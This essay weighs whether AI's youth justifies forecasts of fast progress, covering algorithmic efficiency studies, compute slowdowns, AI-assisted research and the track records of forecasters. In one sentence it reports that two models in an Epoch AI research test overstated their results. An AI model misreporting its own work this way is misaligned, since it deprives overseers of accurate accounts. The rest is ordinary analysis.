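People who argue from immaturity often say that AI is a young field, so its researchers must still have plenty of easy improvements to find. The history of training methods, or algorithms, seems to support them. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance fell almost threefold a year, or by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

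Gundlach and colleagues looked for the discoveries behind this number by training small models with and without well-known improvements and measuring how much computing power each improvement saved. Most of the improvements made training less than twice as efficient. Combined, the improvements they tested and others they found in published research increased efficiency by a factor of less than 100.

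They then compared Transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and it replaced the older LSTM design and is the basis of today's language models. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, and would be about 350-fold at the scale of 2023's models.

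Hoffmann's finding about the best balance between model size and text also matters more at larger scales. By 2023 it contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else in the calculation contributed a factor of 2.6. The combined factor is about 3,360, and two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had considered whether new algorithms change how fast the loss falls with scale and judged the effect negligible.

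If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the field has had one very large algorithmic gain, one moderate one and many small ones, rather than an abundance of easy gains. A forecaster who expects algorithms to keep improving at the old rate is assuming either another discovery as important as the Transformer or continued growth in computing power, which increases the benefit of the old discoveries.

Their example of a newer design shows how much the second of these can exaggerate progress. A "mixture of experts" model uses only part of itself for each word, which makes it about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at any size. Because companies keep making these models bigger, their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but it doesn't grow after the initial doubling when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

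Researchers can miss a good idea early on, because an algorithm that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small experiment. A shortage of computing power would therefore make new discoveries harder to recognise as well as less valuable.

These conclusions depend on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), while the leading models of 2023 had thousands of times more. Ho and colleagues' figure is still 6.5 times as large as the 3,360, and better training text might explain part of the gap. The study also ends before companies began training models to reason, which by one estimate is equivalent to using ten times as much computing power.

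Estimates of more recent progress disagree widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6-fold a year when the training text and model size are fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole training process, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold by finding the model that matched each earlier level of ability with the least computing power for training. This estimate probably reflects imitation as much as discovery, because a company that is catching up can train on a stronger model's answers.

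Even tripling efficiency each year has taken a great deal of work. Cunningham and colleagues assume that total research effort, counting both staff and computing power for experiments, also tripled each year, so efficiency doubled once for each doubling of effort. Chip research is much older, yet density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, based on the 18-fold rise in effort that Bloom and colleagues found. Efficiency and density are different things, and much of the recent spending on AI research may not have produced results yet. Still, this is the opposite of what we would expect if improvements were easier to find in younger technologies.

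### What a slowdown would do to forecasts

Suppose that each doubling of a model's time horizon takes k times as much computing power, and that computing power grows g-fold every year. The time for each doubling, in years, is then

log k ÷ log g

If each doubling requires 2.5 times as much computing power (k = 2.5) and computing power grows fivefold a year (g = 5), a doubling takes 0.57 years, or about seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend. If growth halved on a logarithmic scale, from fivefold a year to about 2.2-fold (the square root of five), each doubling would take twice as long, almost 14 months. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of new AI chips do, a doubling would take one year.

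A slowdown delays distant milestones much more than near ones. Suppose growth drops from fivefold to 2.5-fold two years from now. A milestone four doublings away arrives less than three months late, because most of the progress happens before the slowdown. One ten doublings away arrives almost three years late.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a reason to expect this proportional relationship. In their model, ability depends on the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Efficiency improves through experiments, which also need computing power. If a company divides its chips between training and experiments in a fixed ratio, slower growth in chips slows the growth of both factors, and the growth rate of the time horizon falls by the same proportion.

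They checked part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms across model sizes. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with computing power in a fairly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, but levelled off slightly at the top.

Under OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028, the forecasting model projects that a language model with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The projected delay is seven years for an 80% chance.

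The 2033 date already looks too late. A working month is about 167 hours, only 3.4 doublings above the 16 hours that METR estimated for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Models would reach a working month in the first half of 2028 at seven months per doubling, or in mid-2027 at the more recent rate of four months. Most or all of the progress would come before the slowdown.

The recent acceleration is also a problem for the model. Time horizons began to double faster from about 2024, but training computing power kept growing at close to its earlier rate. Something else must have helped, most likely training models to reason. So time horizons can grow faster without faster growth in computing power, at least for a while. The model is more useful for estimating how a slowdown in computing power growth would affect time horizons if nothing else changed. It also assumes that computing power for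 experiments limits research and that a shortage of researchers never does, which rules out a large speed-up from AI doing the research.

### Can AI remove its own bottlenecks?

Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

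That is a very fast rise, but if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. AI also helps people with the work they still lead, so the true speed-up could be larger. According to Globaïa's summary of METR's October assessment, Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. METR attributes about 80% of that speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and rules out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause. Including other companies' models lowers the estimated speed-up from 2 times to 1.4 times.

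According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of ability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

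Weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His remark is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless a lot changed in those weeks or he was counting help that hasn't changed the overall trend. I give more weight to the report because it included measurements.

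Tests of whether AI can invent new methods have mostly gone badly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked on two questions that researchers had already answered in work not yet published. Those researchers rejected both of the agents' papers.

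AI does much better on well-defined research tasks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in a standard test to nearly all of them in fifteen months. OpenAI's researchers clearly find their agents useful. The median researcher's daily agent use was worth a little over $600 at list prices in mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), and OpenAI puts the figure for October at $2,400.

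*An apple-picking model for AI R&D* distinguishes shallow improvements from deep ones, using the example of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. One deep improvement was Muon, a new way of adjusting a model during training, developed in 2024, which cut the training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. When Prime Intellect had agents work on a version of the contest without internet access, none of them found a fundamentally new method. The newest models still did far better than the others because they chose and ran their experiments more carefully.

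AI seems to be easing one bottleneck, the time it takes skilled people to write code and run experiments. It hasn't yet helped much with choosing what to try. Every experiment also still needs chips, so more agents with more ideas will only lengthen the wait for them.

### Thorstad's objection

Some people expect much more than a twofold speed-up. They think AI will improve itself faster and faster until it is far more intelligent than any human. The philosopher David Thorstad calls this the singularity hypothesis and argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that it rests on growth assumptions nobody has properly supported. He discusses a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

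Thorstad replies that growth like this rarely lasts. A well-known 1960 paper extrapolated world population growth and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. It is now a little over eight billion. Good ideas also get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. Thorstad's examples include computer chips and medicine, where the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Anyone who expects AI to be different should have to give strong evidence.

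The fact that ideas get harder to find is a good objection to simply extending a curve, but it doesn't by itself rule out acceleration. Doubling the density of chips kept getting harder, yet density grew much faster than research effort did. If better chips had increased research effort in proportion, progress would have accelerated despite falling productivity. Better AI might increase research effort this way by adding AI researchers, whereas better chips don't add human ones.

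Whether progress would sustain itself therefore depends on numbers, and Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate them. They ask when AI would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and their condition comes to

r × 6.5 × u > 1

Here r is the return to research, the number of doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort. The 6.5 means tripling efficiency adds about seven ECI points, and u is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra ECI point.

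If r is 1, u must be at least about 15%. Suppose better algorithms triple efficiency, which raises ability by seven points. To triple efficiency again in the same time, researchers need about three times as much effective effort. If each point increases effective effort by 15%, seven points multiply it by about 2.7, which is nearly enough.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate u from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so a fourfold gain puts u at 9% a point. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In August 2026 Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A twofold gain would make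 u only about 4%. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and thinks the effect would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

The threshold is as uncertain as u, because it depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. The table keeps the assumption that research effort triples every year:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research (r) | Lowest u for self-sustaining acceleration |
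|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.43 | 36% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, the 9% from Anthropic's survey is already above the threshold, though the more believable 4% is not. With the 1.6-fold estimate, both are far below it. Most of these numbers support Thorstad's side for now, but not by enough to settle the question, especially as u is probably rising. A much better AI researcher produced far more research in 2026 than it would have in 2023.

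Even if progress passed the threshold, it might soon fall back below it. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that better algorithms need more computing power to give their full benefit, and in this scenario computing power is fixed. AI will also probably be much better at improving some parts of training than others. As with the electric car and its battery, the parts that AI couldn't improve would soon make up most of the cost, and further progress would depend on them.

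## How forecasters have used the argument, and how they did

Since so much about AI's future is uncertain, forecasters have to rely partly on judgement, and some of them write down their reasons. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, has surveyed a panel of 339 experts about AI roughly once a month. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, summarise 1.7 million words of their explanations. Forecasters use each of the four grounds to argue in both directions:

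| Ground | Reason to expect fast progress | Reason to expect slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Youth | Reasoning models are new, so they should improve quickly | No AI-discovered drug has reached the last stage of trials, so few can be on sale by 2027 |
| Trend | Mathematics scores have jumped about 5 points every couple of months | Progress since ChatGPT doesn't justify expecting rapid progress in the next five years |
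| Room | Scores rise fastest in the middle of an S-curve | The steep part of the S-curve is over |
| Bottleneck | Programs can check answers in mathematics, which makes training easier | There won't be enough electricity |

The claim about reasoning models relies on their immaturity alone, though Ge and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same immaturity. In the drug forecast, immaturity is a reason to expect delay, much as it is for GAO. In Murphy and colleagues' summaries, immaturity comes up less often than trends and bottlenecks.

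The two S-curve arguments were about FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, and we can now tell which was better. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling. The best score was 19% when the experts made their forecasts, so anyone who thought the steep part was over was assuming a ceiling below 38%. By the end of 2025 the best score was 41%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

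Other forecasters have explained their reasons at greater length. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. According to the project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, one of its methods extended METR's time-horizon trend until models could match a company's best programmers. This method combines trend extrapolation with a judgement about how long a time horizon models would need to reach that level.

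Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the panel's report, and Sayash Kapoor base their forecast on bottlenecks instead. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that people, companies and laws adapt slowly, so AI will take decades to transform the economy even if the models improve quickly. Neither forecast depends on AI being young.

### Forecasts of test scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of scores on several AI tests. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to rise from 7% to about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. Their forecast for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was also too low, at 57% when the result was about 68%. They were slightly too optimistic about how well image classifiers would resist attacks, predicting 70% when the best result was 67%.

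Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for 2023. Both his forecasts and those of the forecasting site Metaculus were well calibrated. The superforecasters in the original group again expected too little progress in mathematics.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was larger, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts working in teams that had to write down their arguments. Rose Hadshar summarised these arguments with the Forecasting Research Institute. The main reasons for expecting advanced AI included recent progress and the chance that scaling laws would hold, while those against included the chance that scaling laws would fail and the poor record of earlier AI forecasts. AI's immaturity was not among the main reasons on either side.

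Four of the tournament's AI questions have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
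| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error about climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted 32 times as much and the median expert 60 times as much. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, but the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Always expecting more from young technologies would have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate forecasts worse.

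Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

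For 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. They were mostly junior AI professionals and expected faster progress than almost anyone else. Epoch AI compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | At the start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
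| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts of test scores were much better than those of 2021 and 2022. Some of the remaining errors match the reasons forecasters gave. Epoch AI suggests that forecasts for Cybench were too low partly because forecasters relied on a sense that the test was hard and didn't extrapolate the trend. On SWE-Bench Verified, some forecasters expected scores to climb quickly because they thought progress was on the steep part of an S-curve, but scores ended up lower than they expected.

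Experts still tend to expect too little progress. The median expert on the institute's panel predicted a FrontierMath score of 31% for the end of 2025, although the panel made its forecasts months after the AI Digest group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a similar case from the spring of 2026, when the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would achieve by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

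The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's long-run trend. Time horizons had recently been doubling about every four months, and at that rate the forecast would have been 6.4 hours. The experts also predicted that an eight-hour horizon would arrive in 2030. Starting from three hours, even the seven-month trend would reach eight hours by early 2027, so the experts either expected a sharp slowdown or were not extrapolating.

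In 2025 the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to, by the end of 2027. Only one of these seven mathematics problems had been solved in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of anyone solving another by the end of 2027 was about 9%, so the median forecast was close to the historical rate. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was found with AI in November 2026. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still see an event they gave a 10% chance happen. But a tenth of the experts had given a chance of about 45% or more. Many of the more hopeful experts did so because AI was already improving quickly at mathematics.

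Forecasters have also underestimated progress. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance of very early automation because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that had seemed plausible. A few months later, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that new models had beaten expectations, and that their successors had then beaten the raised expectations. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR researcher who made predictions for 2026 on 14 January found within about a month that the ones about software were much too conservative.

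### Forecasts of effects outside the tests

Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have had larger errors than recent forecasts of test scores, and the errors have gone in both directions. The AI Digest forecasters predicted only about half of the three companies' actual revenue. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion a year, when revenue was running at about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. With the right starting figure and the same percentage growth, they would have predicted about $22 billion, which would have removed only 40% of the error. Revenue grew almost fivefold in the year, faster than the trends people were extrapolating.

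The same group expected more than three times as much public concern about technology as there was. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did.

Robotaxis seem to be a case of too much optimism. The median expert on the institute's panel predicted that driverless cars would provide 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from about 0.3% at the end of 2024. One hopeful expert wrote that a technology improves very rapidly once people use it "in the wild". Another extrapolated the growth of Waymo's fleet and got 1.4% by the end of 2027, assuming 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day. Waymo's half a million rides a week in November 2026 come to about 0.5% of that total. Waymo would have to grow thirteenfold in about a year to reach 7% by itself, but it had only doubled in the year to March. The median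 superforecaster predicted 2%, which looks much closer.

*AI 2027* made predictions of both kinds. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, a development that the scenario puts two years after publication would take about three. However, one of the graders said in a comment at Second Thoughts that revenue was ahead of the scenario. *AI 2027 Tracker* (April 2026), a separate scorecard, classed 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track and four as behind. Most of the others were still emerging or impossible to test.

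Such grades can go out of date within months. *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades the 2024 essay of the same name by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It found AI revenue well behind the essay's figure of about $100 billion a year, with OpenAI at about $25 billion and Anthropic at about $20 billion in spring 2026. But Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is a rate of $68 billion a year, which brings the two companies' total to over $90 billion even if OpenAI's revenue hasn't grown since the spring.

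### Dates for human-level AI

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about dates too far off to score, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a consistent shift in the answers towards earlier dates. In a 2022 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In 2023 the date was 2047. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and for that question the date was 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so many of the researchers probably had no settled forecast.

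Superforecasters have been inconsistent in a similar way. In the closing survey of the 2022 tournament, they gave a 3.75% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, would arrive by 2070. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that a model by Epoch AI gives a 53% chance when run with the superforecasters' own forecasts of several inputs. For the experts, the figures were 16% and 65%. The model may well be wrong, since it infers such a large economic change from scaling laws. Still, many of these forecasters seem to have accepted the trends but not the model's conclusion.

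People who do use explicit models also change their minds a lot. When the AI Futures Project improved its model after *AI 2027*, its median date for fully automated programming moved three to five years later, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence. In early 2026, according to the project's update, its two main forecasters cut their estimates of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

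### Solar power and the year 2000

Astral Codex Ten describes how the International Energy Agency (IEA) repeatedly predicted in its yearly report, the *World Energy Outlook*, that the growth of solar power was about to level off, yet solar kept growing. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the IEA expected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that in 2016. The forecast implied growth of about 12% a year, but the actual rate was about 40%.

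The IEA describes such projections as scenarios based on particular policies, not as forecasts. That may excuse the first few errors, but repeating them for years suggests the method was wrong. A forecaster in 2009 could have done better without arguing that solar power was young, because its output was growing fast, its price was falling and it supplied a tiny share of the world's electricity.

Some famous forecasts from 1967 went wrong in the other direction. In *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century, and wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these forecasts. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate the list, and they judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*).

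Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, though some of their forecasts are vague and it isn't entirely clear how sure the two meant to be. Some of the failures may have been errors of timing, because the ratings had a category for things that had not happened yet.

Two of the innovations, lasers and digging with nuclear explosives, were about equally young in 1967. The first laser was seven years old, and the American programme for nuclear digging was ten. The forecast that lasers would have many uses was among the four rated best, while the forecast of nuclear digging was among the four rated worst. Albright found that forecasts about computers and communications were right about 80% of the time, compared with less than half in every other field. He thought this was probably because the parts those technologies depended on had kept improving steadily.

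### Has anyone scored the argument itself?

No published study seems to have scored forecasts based on a technology's youth separately from other forecasts. Researchers would have to record forecasters' reasons before the outcome was known, then compare forecasters who had the same trend data but gave different weight to youth. The institute's panel could support such a study, since it collects written reasons along with forecasts that it can score later. Even then, the reasons people write down may not be the ones that led to their forecasts.

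Kahn and Wiener expected too much of excavation with nuclear explosives but were right about lasers. The tournament's forecasters expected too little of language models and too much of carbon capture. These mixed results suggest that immaturity isn't a reliable reason for optimism. If it were, we would expect forecasters who gave it too little weight to have been too pessimistic about all four technologies.

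Extrapolating measured trends has a better record, at least for AI's test scores and for solar power, where it would have avoided many of the largest errors. But the AI Digest group extrapolated revenue, and its forecast was still too low by almost half.

### Who owes a model?

In May 2026 Scott Alexander argued that people who expect AI progress to level off before it becomes dangerous have the burden of proof. He said they should either present a model of what drives the trend, with figures for things like data centres and algorithms, or, if they are treating AI as a black box, accept the Lindy rule. His examples are the solar forecasts, the S-curve fitted to METR's data and the United Nations' birth-rate projections, which repeatedly predicted that the fall in birth rates would slow.

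Alexander picked these examples because the trends continued, so they can't show how often trends continue. Someone arguing the opposite could list trends that stopped, such as air speed records and iPod storage. But his main point doesn't depend on the examples, because a forecaster who knows that trends end still doesn't know when a particular one will.

People who expect progress to continue often need a model to support their forecast too, because under the Lindy rule a seven-year-old trend will probably last two more years but probably not ten. Anyone who is confident that progress will stop by 2028, or that it will continue until 2036, is departing from the rule.

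People who expect progress to continue also have to explain why a particular point on the graph would be dangerous, or even important. Kokotajlo, for example, used to think that a model would need an 80% time horizon of about three years before a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI, but he later lowered that figure. A tenfold error in the requirement would move the forecast date by only 13 months if horizons keep doubling every four months, but could determine whether models ever meet the requirement if horizons stop growing.

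In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini is unsure who has the burden of proof. He begins by saying that anyone who claims we can build a machine that outperforms people at everything should have to show that we can. He then suggests that once scaling has worked across six orders of magnitude, perhaps anyone who says it will fail in the next three should have to explain why.

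Carlini recommends very wide error bars on forecasts about language models. In March 2025 he thought they might outdo human experts at most mental work within three to five years, or might improve only in ordinary ways. He had been badly wrong before, because he regarded language models as toys until several years after GPT-2. He found no physical law that limits them the way physics stops a hot-air balloon from reaching the moon. But he thinks progress could plateau, and gives NASA as an example. Its share of the American budget grew about fortyfold in its first seven years, and anyone extrapolating from the 1960s would have expected bases on the moon. Instead, its share fell by half within the next five years.

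Wide error bars are often sensible, and the Brier score, a standard way of scoring forecasts, shows when. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Someone who always says 90% does better than that only if the events happen more than 70% of the time. If Kahn and Wiener were about 92.5% sure of each item on their list, they scored about 0.47, much worse than if they had said 50% every time.

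However, the error bars should narrow as evidence comes in. Carlini asked sceptics to name in advance something that language models would never do, and suggested that generating new knowledge might be the last such barrier. AI has since found proofs of famous open problems. In his plateau scenario, progress would continue for a year or two and then stop, but 21 months later METR's time horizons were still doubling about every four months. Suppose a forecaster in March 2025 thought a plateau had a 50% chance of happening and, if it did happen, a 50% chance of being visible by now. Since no plateau is visible, the forecaster should now put the chance of one at 33%.
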